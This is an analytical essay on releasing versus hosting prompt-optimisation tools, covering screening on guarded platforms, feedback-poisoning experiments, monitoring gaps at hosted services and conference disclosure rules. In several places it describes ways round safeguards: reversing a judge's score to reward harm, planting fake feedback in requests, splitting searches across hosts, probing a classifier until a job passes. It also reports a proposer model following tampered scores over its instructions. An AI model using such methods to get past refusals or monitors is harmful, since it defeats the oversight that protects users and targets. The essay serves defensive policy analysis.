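Marginal risk concerns what misusers gain from publication, but publication also helps people who build defences. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide which side gains more. The table shows how they apply to a prompt optimiser.

| Factor | Likely answer for a prompt optimiser |
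|---|---|
| Could attackers discover it themselves? | Programmers could build a basic version; many others could not |
| Would attackers share it? | Easily, since the code is a few files and a finished prompt is plain text |
| Would they notice and understand it? | Code with a guide would reach more people than a technical paper |
| Does the release contain everything they need? | Search code lacks a harmful judge and examples; a finished prompt may need nothing more |
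| Can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | Yes, often by reversing the judge's score |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Large AI companies could build one; small firms and outside researchers might not |
| Can defenders use it, and would more people work on solutions? | Yes, anyone with access to a model could search for weaknesses or defensive prompts |
| Does a good solution exist? | Partly for weakened refusals; much less so for persuasive text that models may legitimately write |
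| Can the solution spread cheaply? | Yes for hosted models; no for private copies of open-weight models or for people's habits |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. The zone differs for each part of a release. Code matters most to less capable attackers, since experts can recreate it from the paper, while trained parameters matter most to people who can't afford the training. This fits the evidence on rebuilding and means that publishing the paper without the code mainly hinders less skilled attackers.

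They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can send out a fix for those. The argument applies well to optimised scam messages, but less well to a prompt that gets past a hosted model's refusals, because the host can change its own system.

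Shevlane and Dafoe also reject an argument that matters a great deal in the invented example. They think researchers should ignore whether someone else may soon publish the same thing, or whether a paper adds little to existing work, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, measure risk against the tools people already have. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection is serious because if ten teams each publish on the grounds that the other nine will, together they create the substitutes they use as an excuse. A common rule would come too late for optimisers that are already public, but it could still make a difference for a much better one that only a few teams know how to build.

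### What withholding can still achieve

Withholding prevents more misuse when the private part is hard to recreate. This would be true of a large proposer model that took months of computing time to produce. It might also be true of a collection of successful attacks that a company had gathered from its own users, because no paper contains enough detail to regenerate it. The scored persuasion conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues held back are similar. An expert-built judge could also be worth withholding if its purpose would be useful to a misuser. In each case, the makers can still publish the search code.

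A short delay can also help by giving a model's developer time to fix a flaw. Suppose an optimiser finds a prompt that gets past a hosted model's refusals. The developer needs three weeks to fix the problem, and an outsider would need six weeks to rebuild the optimiser and find a similar prompt. If the optimiser's makers withhold both the prompt and the code for three weeks, the prompt no longer works when they publish it. If the fix takes sixteen weeks, the outsider has a working prompt for the last ten, even if the makers publish nothing. Fixing one weakness doesn't stop the code from finding others, so delaying the prompt's release does more good than delaying the code's.

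The delay is useful only if the fix reaches the models that attackers use. The operator of a hosted model can filter requests and answers, change the system prompt, or deploy a retrained model. The fix may be incomplete, but once the operator has updated its servers, every new request goes through the changed system and users can't keep the old version.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights and ask download sites to remove the old ones, but as Kapoor and colleagues explain, it can't revoke existing copies, and users can pass them on. A business that uses the model in a product has good reason to install the correction, but someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. A misuser who does install the correction may be able to fine-tune its safeguards away. Companies that run open-weight models for customers can still put filters around their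 own copies. A few weeks' warning would therefore help them protect those customers, but it wouldn't stop misusers who run their own copies.

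## What would a guarded platform check, and what would it miss?

A guarded platform can check who its users are, what they ask the optimiser to search for and what the search finds. It will miss misuse that looks like ordinary work, and it can't stop anyone from downloading DSPy's optimisers instead. Its value depends on how well the checks separate harmful jobs from legitimate ones, and on how many honest users they turn away.

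### The case for hosting

The main argument for hosting is that the operator sees every job, so it can refuse misuse, close accounts and update its checks as it learns, which nobody can do for copies of open code.

Records from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest how much an operator can see. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures leave out accounts that Anthropic never caught, so they can't show how common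 misuse is.

Anthropic then used the findings to extend its classifiers (programs that sort requests by type of harm) to cover the behaviour most typical of high-risk accounts. On its most capable models, it also blocks prohibited requests as they arrive.

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, also appears to have tightened its checks on Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. In April 2026, AWS described an automated system that stored no inputs or outputs and involved no human review. By November, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS was keeping all traffic to two Claude models for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some customers. Under the same policy, its staff could also review what the classifiers flagged. The later text covers AWS's European cloud, so some of the difference may be regional.

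A guarded platform has more control over the search for prompts than over the prompts it returns. Closing an account stops it from running more jobs, but the user keeps any prompt the platform has already returned. The accounts in Anthropic's data had used Claude for malicious work before the company banned them, and attackers sometimes get past hosted safeguards altogether.

### An invented example: testing a bank's chatbot

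Suppose a security consultancy asks a guarded platform to search for messages that make a bank's chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. The consultancy says the bank hired it for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. The same job, run with the same code, is useful if that claim is true and an attack if it is false.

The platform first asks for a name, payment details and a stated purpose, and uses them to decide whether to open an account and which kinds of job the account may run. Someone using a stolen identity could pass this check, while an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them might fail it. Anyone can invent a purpose, but a reviewer can still compare it with the job they submit. Some model developers already ask for more. Anthropic, for example, routes higher-risk security work through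 a verification programme.

Apparent expertise is a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an account's technical skill and the rest of its risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A platform that approved apparent beginners without further checks would therefore miss some of the riskiest users.

The platform would next ask the consultancy to prove its authority over the target model. It could generate a random code and ask the consultancy to have the bank post the code on the bank's website. If the code appears, someone at the bank has cooperated, and the platform can allow the search. A weaker test, such as asking for a working access key, would show only that the consultancy can use the chatbot.

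Proof of authority also offers little protection for open-weight models. Anyone can download a copy, show that they control it, run the search on it, and then use the resulting prompt against someone else's copy. The prompt may also work on a different model, as some of GEPA's prompts did.

The platform then checks the objective and the examples. It can read a marking scheme written in plain English, but a judge written as code is harder to interpret. A program that gives 1 point for matching a reference answer looks the same whether the answers are names of complaint queues or something dangerous, so the platform has to read the examples too. If the judge runs on the user's own server, the platform may see only the scores.

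A stricter platform would run the judge on some answers already known to be safe or unsafe. If the unsafe ones consistently score higher, the objective rewards harm. This test would expose the reversed score, 1 − *J*, even if the code were hard to read. It would also flag the consultancy's job, because a red-teamer and an attacker reward the same answers, so the platform would have to rely on the proof of authority to tell them apart. For persuasive messages, harmful and legitimate objectives may be identical, since a fraudster and an honest shop could both score a payment reminder by how many people pay.

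During the search, the proposer model reads the failures and may refuse to write the next candidate. On a hosted platform, the user can't replace it with a more willing one, as they could with the open code. But the proposer model usually sees only a small request for improvement at each step, and it may not recognise what the series is leading to. It may also refuse to help the consultancy even after the bank has given permission.

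The platform can also read the candidates and the target model's replies, and it can drop a candidate, stop the job or withhold the result. Whatever the objective, a useful test is to run the starting prompt and the final prompt on the same set of harmful requests and compare how often the target model complies. A large rise would be a warning sign in a job described as sorting support tickets, but the bank is paying the consultancy to look for such a rise. The test would miss a fraudulent payment reminder, because the target model need not become more willing to answer harmful requests.

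Limits on search attempts reduce the damage from a mistaken approval. A GEPA search can take thousands of attempts, so a limit of 500 for new accounts would cut many searches short, including those of honest users with difficult tasks. A patient misuser could get around the limit by starting a second job from the prompt the first one returned. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, a guide to the company's hosted tool, recommends repeated runs of this kind for ordinary work, so a restart isn't suspicious in itself.

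Finally, the platform keeps logs, and people review some of them. Reviewers can find patterns that aren't visible in any single job, such as five new accounts that submit nearly identical examples. The highest-risk campaign in Anthropic's data used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had linked the steps so that an AI agent could carry them out with little supervision. A reviewer who looked at one request at a time could easily have missed this. Review often comes too late to stop the first harmful prompt, but the platform can then close the account, look for related ones and revise its earlier checks.

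The platform also has to combine the results of these checks. Guru and colleagues add three signals: the user's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or possible impact. They chose not to multiply them because a single zero would make the whole score zero. Suppose the consultancy's job scores 0 for evidence of bad intent, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.8 for impact. The product is 0, which would hide the job from reviewers, while the sum is 1.7 out of 3. The drawback is that the sum measures how concerning a case looks, not whether an attack would succeed.

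### Screening for rare misuse

If misuse is rare, most of the jobs that even an accurate screen flags will be honest. Suppose the platform receives 10,000 jobs a month, 50 of which are malicious, and an automated screen flags 90% of the malicious jobs and 2% of the honest ones. It catches 45 malicious jobs and misses 5, but it also flags 199 of the 9,950 honest jobs. Only 45 of its 244 flags, or about 18%, are correct.

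In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where *π* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious jobs the screen catches, and *f* is the share of honest jobs it wrongly flags. The next table changes one of these at a time. Fractions of a job are averages over many months.

| Malicious jobs per 10,000 | Share of malicious jobs caught | Share of honest jobs flagged | Malicious jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
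|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 2% | 49.5 | 199 | 20% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |

Because honest jobs far outnumber malicious ones, cutting false alarms to a tenth raises the share of flags that are correct from 18% to 69%, while catching more malicious jobs barely changes it. Without that cut, if misuse is ten times rarer than the platform assumed, only about one flag in 45 is correct.

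If the platform refused every flagged job, it would turn away 199 honest users a month. Suppose people review the flagged jobs instead, at 20 minutes a job and $60 an hour. Reviewing all 244 takes about 81 hours and costs $4,880. If the reviewers correctly reject 40 of the 45 malicious jobs and wrongly reject 10 of the 199 honest ones, 80% of their refusals are right. The platform pays $122 for each malicious job it stops, and 189 honest users get their results after a delay.

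Review also lets through five of the flagged malicious jobs. With the five the screen missed, ten of the original 50 now succeed, twice as many as if the platform had refused every flagged job. Whether review is worthwhile depends on the harm those jobs could do. A platform might refuse flagged jobs in a field such as weapons science and send flagged marketing jobs to a reviewer.

Finding the missed jobs by hand would be expensive. The 9,756 unflagged jobs contain five malicious ones, or about one in 1,950. At $20 a review, random checks would cost about $39,000 for each malicious job found, even if the reviewers recognised every one. The platform would do better to look for links between unflagged jobs and accounts it has already closed.

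The 90% figure applies to a single job, and misusers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Closing the account after the first confirmed misuse makes this harder, because the person needs a new identity each time. Someone who needs a steady supply of new prompts from one account would have a one in 1,000 chance of passing three times in a row. Hosting is therefore better at stopping repeated misuse than at preventing someone from obtaining a single prompt.

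A real operator wouldn't know how many malicious jobs it had missed. It could estimate this by submitting harmful jobs of its own and counting how many the screen caught. If the screen caught 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for similar jobs would probably be between about 83% and 95%. Real misusers may disguise their jobs better than the operator's staff do, so even 83% could be too high.

### Corrupted feedback

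A platform that checks its users can still return a harmful prompt to an honest user. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an outsider tampers with the requests or scores that an optimiser learns from. This could happen to a company that uses customers' messages to improve its chatbot's system prompt, particularly if privacy rules prevent staff from reading them. It could also happen if the company buys its scores from an outside service that an attacker has broken into.

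They used the optimiser TextGrad, with GPT-4.1 as both the target model and the proposer model. The search ran for 50 steps on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. At each step, they measured the share of 300 other harmful requests that the target model complied with. This share began at 7% or 8%. The table gives the highest share reached during the search minus the starting share.

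| What the optimiser received | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | −2 |
| Harmful requests, scored by a second helpfulness model | +16 |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | +18 |
| Scores that secretly rewarded harm | +48 |
| Fake feedback planted in the requests, with the helpfulness score | +23 |
| Fake feedback planted in the requests, with the correctness score | +48 |
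| Fake feedback, with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless set | +10 |
| Fake feedback, with the boundaries of each request marked | +7 |

Harmful requests alone did little damage with the first helpfulness score. After the first batch, the proposer model wrote safety instructions into the prompt, although its task was only to improve helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this score partly measured safety. With scores that separated helpfulness from safety more cleanly, compliance with harmful requests rose, even though nobody had tampered with anything. A platform that offers a ready-made judge therefore makes a safety decision when it chooses what the judge measures.

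The 48-point rise shows that the proposer model's caution gave little protection once the scores rewarded the opposite. Zhao and colleagues still told the model to optimise for helpfulness, but it optimised for the scores instead. A second optimiser, Trace, gave a similar rise of 45 points.

The fake feedback is more worrying for a platform because the attacker doesn't need access to the judge. They only need to send messages containing text that looks like a score, which the proposer model may treat as real. The defence puts markers around each customer's message so that the proposer model can distinguish scores written by the customer from real ones. This reduced the rise from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score. The remaining 7 points matter, and Zhao and colleagues say the defence doesn't fully prevent the attack.

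The measure takes the worst moment in each search, whereas a user would normally keep the prompt with the best score, which might be safer. The tests also covered only one target model. But the defence would be easier to roll out on a hosted platform, which could add the markers to every customer's jobs in a single update, while users of open code would each have to install a new version. The platform could also watch for a falling score, since the average was slightly lower under the fake-feedback attack, or compare scores from several independent judges and stop a job when they differ sharply.

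### What existing hosted optimisers check

Several large companies already host tools that improve prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) announced one of the newest in May 2026, a tool to improve prompts for a current model or move them to up to four others. AWS's *Define evaluation methods* covers its scoring. Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* describes a similar tool. The data company Databricks offers GEPA as a trial feature, described in its *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*. Anthropic has a simpler prompt improver that rewrites a prompt in four steps, and Anthropic doesn't describe a scoring loop for it.

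| Service | How the user sets the objective | Safety as part of the score | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ratings, written critiques or automatic graders | If the user adds it | None stated |
| Anthropic | Optional feedback and example answers | No score described | Four rewriting steps |
| AWS | Up to five short criteria, a marking scheme or the user's own code | Not among the default criteria | Undisclosed stopping rules |
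| Google Cloud | Standard measures, plus at most one written by the user | Optional | 10 to 20 rounds when rewriting instructions |
| Databricks | Ready-made or custom scorers | Optional | The user can cap the number of scoring calls |

None of these five guides describes a check on the user's purpose, a screen for harmful objectives or a test of whether the user has authority over the target model. Google's tool requires account permissions, but these control who can use the customer's own cloud project. OpenAI tells users to review the optimised prompt by hand before deploying it, because it may perform worse on some inputs. The limits in the table seem mainly intended to control time and cost. The companies may run checks that they don't describe in their user guides, so a harmful job might still be blocked.

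Amazon's tool shows how an objective could escape notice. The user can supply a program that runs in their own AWS account and scores the target model's answers. The default judge, a Claude model, scores accuracy, completeness and expression. If a user adds a marking scheme, the service gives it extra weight and tells the judge to put it first when criteria conflict. Honest customers want this, but it also means that the built-in criteria wouldn't restrain a harmful objective much. The judge model might still refuse to apply it. According to AWS's *How Advanced Prompt Optimization works*, all the model calls also run in the customer's account.

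Those calls still pass through the company's general monitoring of its models. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers have flagged for up to 30 days. If AWS suspects a violation, it can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access if the customer doesn't provide one. Google Cloud may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised staff read them. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", it keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days.

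This monitoring has gaps. Google doesn't log prompts by default for customers with a separate master agreement, and others can apply for an exemption, though the rules are stricter for Advanced AI. Monitoring model calls captures their text but may not reveal their purpose. Each call from a harmful search could look like an ordinary request, and the scoring program that connects the calls never passes through a model. Google's optimiser also supports small models that customers run on their own machines, where the host's classifiers may not see the replies.

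Who sees the records of a model's use can depend on which company hosts it. For Claude Fable 5, Google requires customers to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic, the model's developer, but AWS doesn't pass the records it retains to Anthropic. If someone divided a search between the two hosts, each host would have only part of the pattern, and Anthropic wouldn't receive AWS's part.

Strict screening at Databricks would protect the company's own computers and reputation, but a competent person who wanted to misuse GEPA could run it elsewhere.

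### Hosted fine-tuning

Companies that host fine-tuning face a similar problem, since customers supply examples that change how a model behaves. An earlier policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, argues that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Customers can't access the parameters directly, but their examples can still weaken the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

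A platform can limit who gets access. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, announced its fine-tuning service Tinker on 1 October 2025. *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the service opened as a private beta and that interested organisations had to contact the company. This gave Thinking Machines a chance to question applicants before they could train anything. Vetting applicants can't show what an approved customer will upload later, so the host would also have to screen the training examples and test the finished model.

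OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and inactive customers lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can't create new jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't attribute the closure to misuse. It also plans to close the dataset-based version of its prompt optimiser, and the testing platform it belongs to, on 30 November 2026.

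A fine-tuning host has an advantage over a prompt platform if it keeps the new parameters on its computers, because it can monitor the finished model and switch it off when misuse is discovered. A prompt platform loses control of a prompt once the user copies it, unless the same company also hosts the target model. That company could watch for the prompt in later requests and block it, which is a reason for one operator to run both the optimiser and the target model.

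### Should the checks be public?

Keeping the platform's classifier secret makes it harder to disguise a harmful job. If the classifier were public, a misuser could run it themselves and reword a job until it passed, which is the kind of search that a prompt optimiser automates. But users can still learn about a secret classifier, because each acceptance or refusal reveals something about how it decides. The platform can slow this down by limiting repeated attempts and by not telling users which phrase caused a refusal, though the second measure also leaves honest users guessing what to change.

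Secret checks are also harder to trust. Customers can't tell whether the platform applies them fairly, and outside researchers can't find faults such as a tendency to flag ordinary medical questions. The operator may also overrate a check that has been tested only against people who don't know how it works, as was the case with the rewriting rule in *AlcaTRAz*.

Operators currently publish some details and withhold others. AWS publishes the full prompt for its default judge, which helps customers understand their scores. The judge measures quality, so knowing its prompt doesn't help anyone get past a misuse check. Google publishes how long it keeps prompts, who may read them and what can happen to an account. Guru and colleagues describe the behaviour that Anthropic's classifiers now look for, without releasing the classifiers.

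A prompt-optimisation platform could make a similar split between what it publishes and what it keeps private. It could publish its rules, how long it keeps records, how to appeal, and its estimated error rates. In the invented month above, it would report that it had refused 50 jobs, about 10 of them probably by mistake. It could keep the classifier and its thresholds private but let independent auditors test them. The harmful jobs that the operator submits to test its own screen should also stay private, because a misuser who saw them would know what to avoid.

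## What do users and researchers lose when the code is not public?

When the makers of a prompt optimiser keep its code private, other people can't inspect the tool, change it or keep a copy. They have to trust the makers' account of how well it works, send their data to someone else's computers, and stop using the tool when the makers shut it down. Publishing the code would prevent only some of these losses, because most optimisers also depend on hosted language models, which can change or disappear too.

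### Checking the makers' claims

Anyone with the source code can find out what an optimiser does. DSPy's code, for example, shows that SIMBA picks its final prompt without using unseen examples. Users of a hosted tool that did the same would see only a good score, which might be too high. Public code also makes fair comparisons possible. Without it, the researchers who wanted to test PE2 could test only their own substitute.

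Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has made a similar objection to Anthropic's decision to withhold a system from the public. In comments to the press, which the institute reprints, she points out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. Anthropic presented the lack of a release, even a limited one for independent evaluation, as a public service. In her view, this "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Ajder, another expert in the same press article, thought Anthropic's claims appeared substantial.

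A company can answer part of Khlaaf's objection without releasing the system, by publishing error rates and comparisons with other tools. But outsiders would still have to take those figures on trust, so her point about independent evaluation stands.

Some companies let outsiders evaluate their models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS evaluated the model independently. But key parts of the risk report remain redacted, and other researchers can't reproduce the safety results. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they can currently observe.

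They call the wider pattern an "evidential inversion", meaning that the claims with the greatest consequences often have the least reproducible evidence. A guarded platform could easily add to this pattern, because its makers' most important claim would be that their checks prevent misuse, and outsiders would find that claim especially hard to test.

### Repeating earlier results

OpenAI's Codex shows how quickly users can lose access to a hosted tool. Codex was a set of models that turned plain English into code, and OpenAI (2021) opened it to a first group of users on 10 August 2021. (OpenAI reused the name for different products in 2025.) On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access that Thursday. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, wrote that the three days' notice was shaking people's confidence in building on OpenAI's platform.

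According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. This estimate is based on a search of computer-science preprints, which found 96 that named Codex in their abstracts and probably missed others. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, but a researcher who gets a different result from a different model can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

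The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that, after complaints, OpenAI promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. Researchers had to apply, and AI Snake Oil objected that nobody outside the company knew who would qualify, how long approval would take or when the access would end. OpenAI did keep at least one of the models running for a while. Its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure of that model on 2 June, ten weeks after Codex was due to close.

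Users of Google's Perspective API have had much more warning of its closure. This free service, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored text from 0 to 1 for toxicity since 2017. Its makers define toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, requests for access ended in February 2026 and the service stops on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate toxicity tool and a change in its own mission, and doesn't mention misuse.

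Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. In both uses, any error in its scores passed into the results.

The scores had also changed over the years, because Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore a standard set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking also changed. If a developer had scored a chatbot's replies before the update, optimised its prompt, and scored the new replies after the update, they could have credited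 the prompt with an improvement that came from the retrained scoring model.

Even with long notice, nobody can rescore old text to check a published result after the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Other researchers can use them to study how the service behaved, but not to score new text.

Hosted prompt optimisers can shut down in the same way. When OpenAI closes the dataset-based version of its optimiser, users will keep their finished prompts but be unable to repeat the search that produced them.

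Public search code would help users and researchers only if the models also remained available. An optimiser's results depend on the target model, the proposer model and the judge as well as the code. Anyone who keeps GEPA's code and a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3 8B should be able to repeat the original searches on that model in ten years, but they can repeat the searches on GPT-4.1 Mini only while OpenAI offers it.

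Published code can also stop working. *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse*, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, describes broken links, missing components and changes in the software a program depends on. Mirkovic and Balenson, whose work it covers, propose "living artifacts", which other scientists would keep updating while the original version stays preserved. That takes effort, but outsiders can repair old public code, whereas only the company can repair a closed service.

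### Privacy and access

A customer of a hosted optimiser must send it the current prompt, the examples and usually the results. A hospital, for example, might want a better prompt for summarising patients' notes. The best examples are real notes with summaries that doctors have corrected, and the proposer model has to read the ones that went wrong. Privacy law may forbid the hospital from sending them. Researchers face a milder version of this problem with unpublished data, and NeurIPS warns its authors that some tools, including free ones, may keep what users enter and train on it.

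With open code, the hospital could run the search on its own computers. The notes would stay there only if the target model, the proposer model and the judge also ran there, because the operator of any hosted model used in the search would see at least some of the notes.

A platform could instead promise to delete each customer's data as soon as the job ends. Deletion would protect the hospital, but it would also destroy the records that reviewers use to link suspicious accounts.

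The host also decides who may use the tool. It may require a credit card, an address in a supported country or an employer who can confirm the user's identity. A small charity may need to test its chatbot as much as a bank does, but find these conditions harder to meet. Even free tools can restrict access. Jigsaw's Perspective was free, but people had to apply to use it, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the criteria for accepting them were opaque.

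Users of open code also pay for model calls, but they can choose a cheaper model or a shorter search, and they don't need anyone's approval. A host could reduce its platform's disadvantages by waiving fees and publishing its approval criteria. This would most help defenders who can prove who they are, but it would do little for independent researchers, whose applications may look much like those of misusers.

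### Safety reasons and business reasons

Khlaaf also thinks that withholding the system serves Anthropic's "safety first" image. Keeping code private benefits a company in other ways too, since competitors can't copy it, customers have to keep paying, and outsiders are less likely to discover weak results. These benefits don't make the safety reason false, because a company that sincerely feared misuse would also withhold the code. People who publish their code can have mixed motives as well, because it attracts citations, users and free improvements, which may tempt them to play down the risk.

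Outsiders can't observe a company's motive, but they can look at decisions where safety and profit call for different choices. A company worried only about misuse would have little reason to hide its error rates or refuse all independent evaluation. It would also try to withhold only the risky part. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this when they withheld most of their persuasion transcripts but not their analysis code. By contrast, a contract that banned customers from publishing comparisons with rival tools would protect sales without preventing misuse.

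### The burden of running a service

A university group may be unable to run a guarded platform even if it thinks one would be safer. Someone has to review jobs, answer appeals, fix security flaws and protect customers' data for as long as people depend on the tool. At the rate in the invented screening example, reviews alone would take about half of a full-time job and cost nearly $59,000 a year. This work is hard to sustain because research grants end and the doctoral students who know the code leave.

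A wealthy owner doesn't guarantee that a tool will last, either. Jigsaw is closing Perspective even though it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern such tools themselves. They argue that the obstacle is how little their field values this work, rather than a lack of technical ability.

A badly run platform could even add to the risk, because someone who broke into it might find every customer's prompts and a collection of successful attacks. The group could ask a cloud company or a public body to host the tool, but the new host would have its own priorities and could close it as Jigsaw did. A gated release would be easier to sustain, because the group would have to vet applicants but wouldn't have to keep a service running.

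### What NeurIPS and USENIX ask of authors

Research conferences also influence the decision. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack its checklist without reviewing them. In the checklist, it asks authors who release data or models with a high risk of misuse to describe their safeguards, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS recognises that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

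The checklist question covers data and models but not search code. Wu and colleagues, who published the code of the optimiser EVOREFUSE, answered that the question didn't apply to them because their datasets were safe. They didn't discuss whether someone could adapt the optimiser to a harmful objective. They answered yes to another checklist question, about both positive and negative effects on society, but mentioned only positive ones.

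Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also answered in *CUCo* that the safeguards question didn't apply. Their software uses a language model to search for faster programs for graphics processors, and they see no dual-use risk in releasing it. That view is easier to accept for processor code than for a tool that rewrites prompts. Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are.

In its guidance on social effects, NeurIPS says that a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks needn't mention that people could use it to train deepfake models faster. The makers of a general prompt optimiser could reasonably think the same applies to them. But a prompt optimiser can lead to harm more directly, since Shamsi and colleagues found that general-purpose optimisers can weaken a model's safeguards without any training.

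NeurIPS doesn't require authors to publish their code. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it has no public code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. Authors must still offer a reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results, and access for registered users may be enough. A guarded platform could therefore satisfy NeurIPS, at least while it remains available.

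The USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer-security conference, expects authors to publish their artifacts by default. These are the code, data, models and other materials needed to evaluate a paper. Under USENIX's preliminary rules for 2027, every paper needs an "Open Science" appendix that covers its artifacts, and acceptance depends on the authors publishing every artifact that can be public. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep an artifact private, but it asks authors to submit even that artifact for review if they can. Only the assigned reviewers may see it, and they must keep it as confidential as the paper. Authors who can't submit it must explain why.

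The 2026 USENIX rules clarify this exception. Authors may withhold an artifact to stop attackers from using it before defences are in place, but that reason no longer applies once the defences exist. If authors can't share one part, USENIX still expects them to publish the rest, and it will reject papers that withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason. Another security conference, ACM CCS, also asks authors to justify anything they withhold and accepts deployment risk as a reason.

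USENIX required an appendix on ethics in 2026 but only strongly encourages one for 2027, although reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. In the 2027 call, USENIX refers authors to its 2026 guidelines, where it accepts that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. It also expects researchers who find a vulnerability to tell the responsible party at once unless they have strong reasons to wait. A team with a risky optimiser could follow all these rules by reporting the weaknesses it found, publishing the harmless parts and showing the reviewers the rest.

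### Ways to reduce the losses

Several arrangements could repair some of these losses without making the code public.

| Arrangement | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access for reviewers | Verification of one paper's claims | Later checks, repetition by others, access |
| Independent audit | Verification, and some doubts about motive | Repetition by others, access |
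| Fixed versions | Unannounced changes | Closure, privacy, access |
| Deposit of the code with a third party | Closure, and the burden of running a service indefinitely | Privacy and access while the service is open |
| Running the tool on the user's premises | Privacy, and dependence on the host's servers | Access for people the makers don't approve |

Reviewers can check whether the code matches the paper, but they have limited time and can't share what they saw. Readers therefore need to know what kind of check the reviewers did. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to the badges awarded by ACM, a computing society, which distinguish artifacts that anyone can obtain from those that reviewers have examined or validated.

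They propose that NeurIPS apply the same idea to claims that an advanced model is safe. Authors who publish their evidence could make such claims as usual. Those who show it only to a confidential panel or approved auditors would have to publish a summary, justify what they left out and state what the reviewers saw. Authors who can't show it to anyone could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Under a similar rule, the makers of a guarded platform couldn't cite secret tests as proof that its screen works.

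An auditor can go further than a reviewer by running the tool for weeks, comparing it with public optimisers and measuring how often its checks fail. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' argument that seeing only a system's outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit, so the auditor should also see the code. If the company could stop the auditor from publishing bad results, the audit would do little to settle doubts about motive. The audit would also go out of date when the makers changed the tool.

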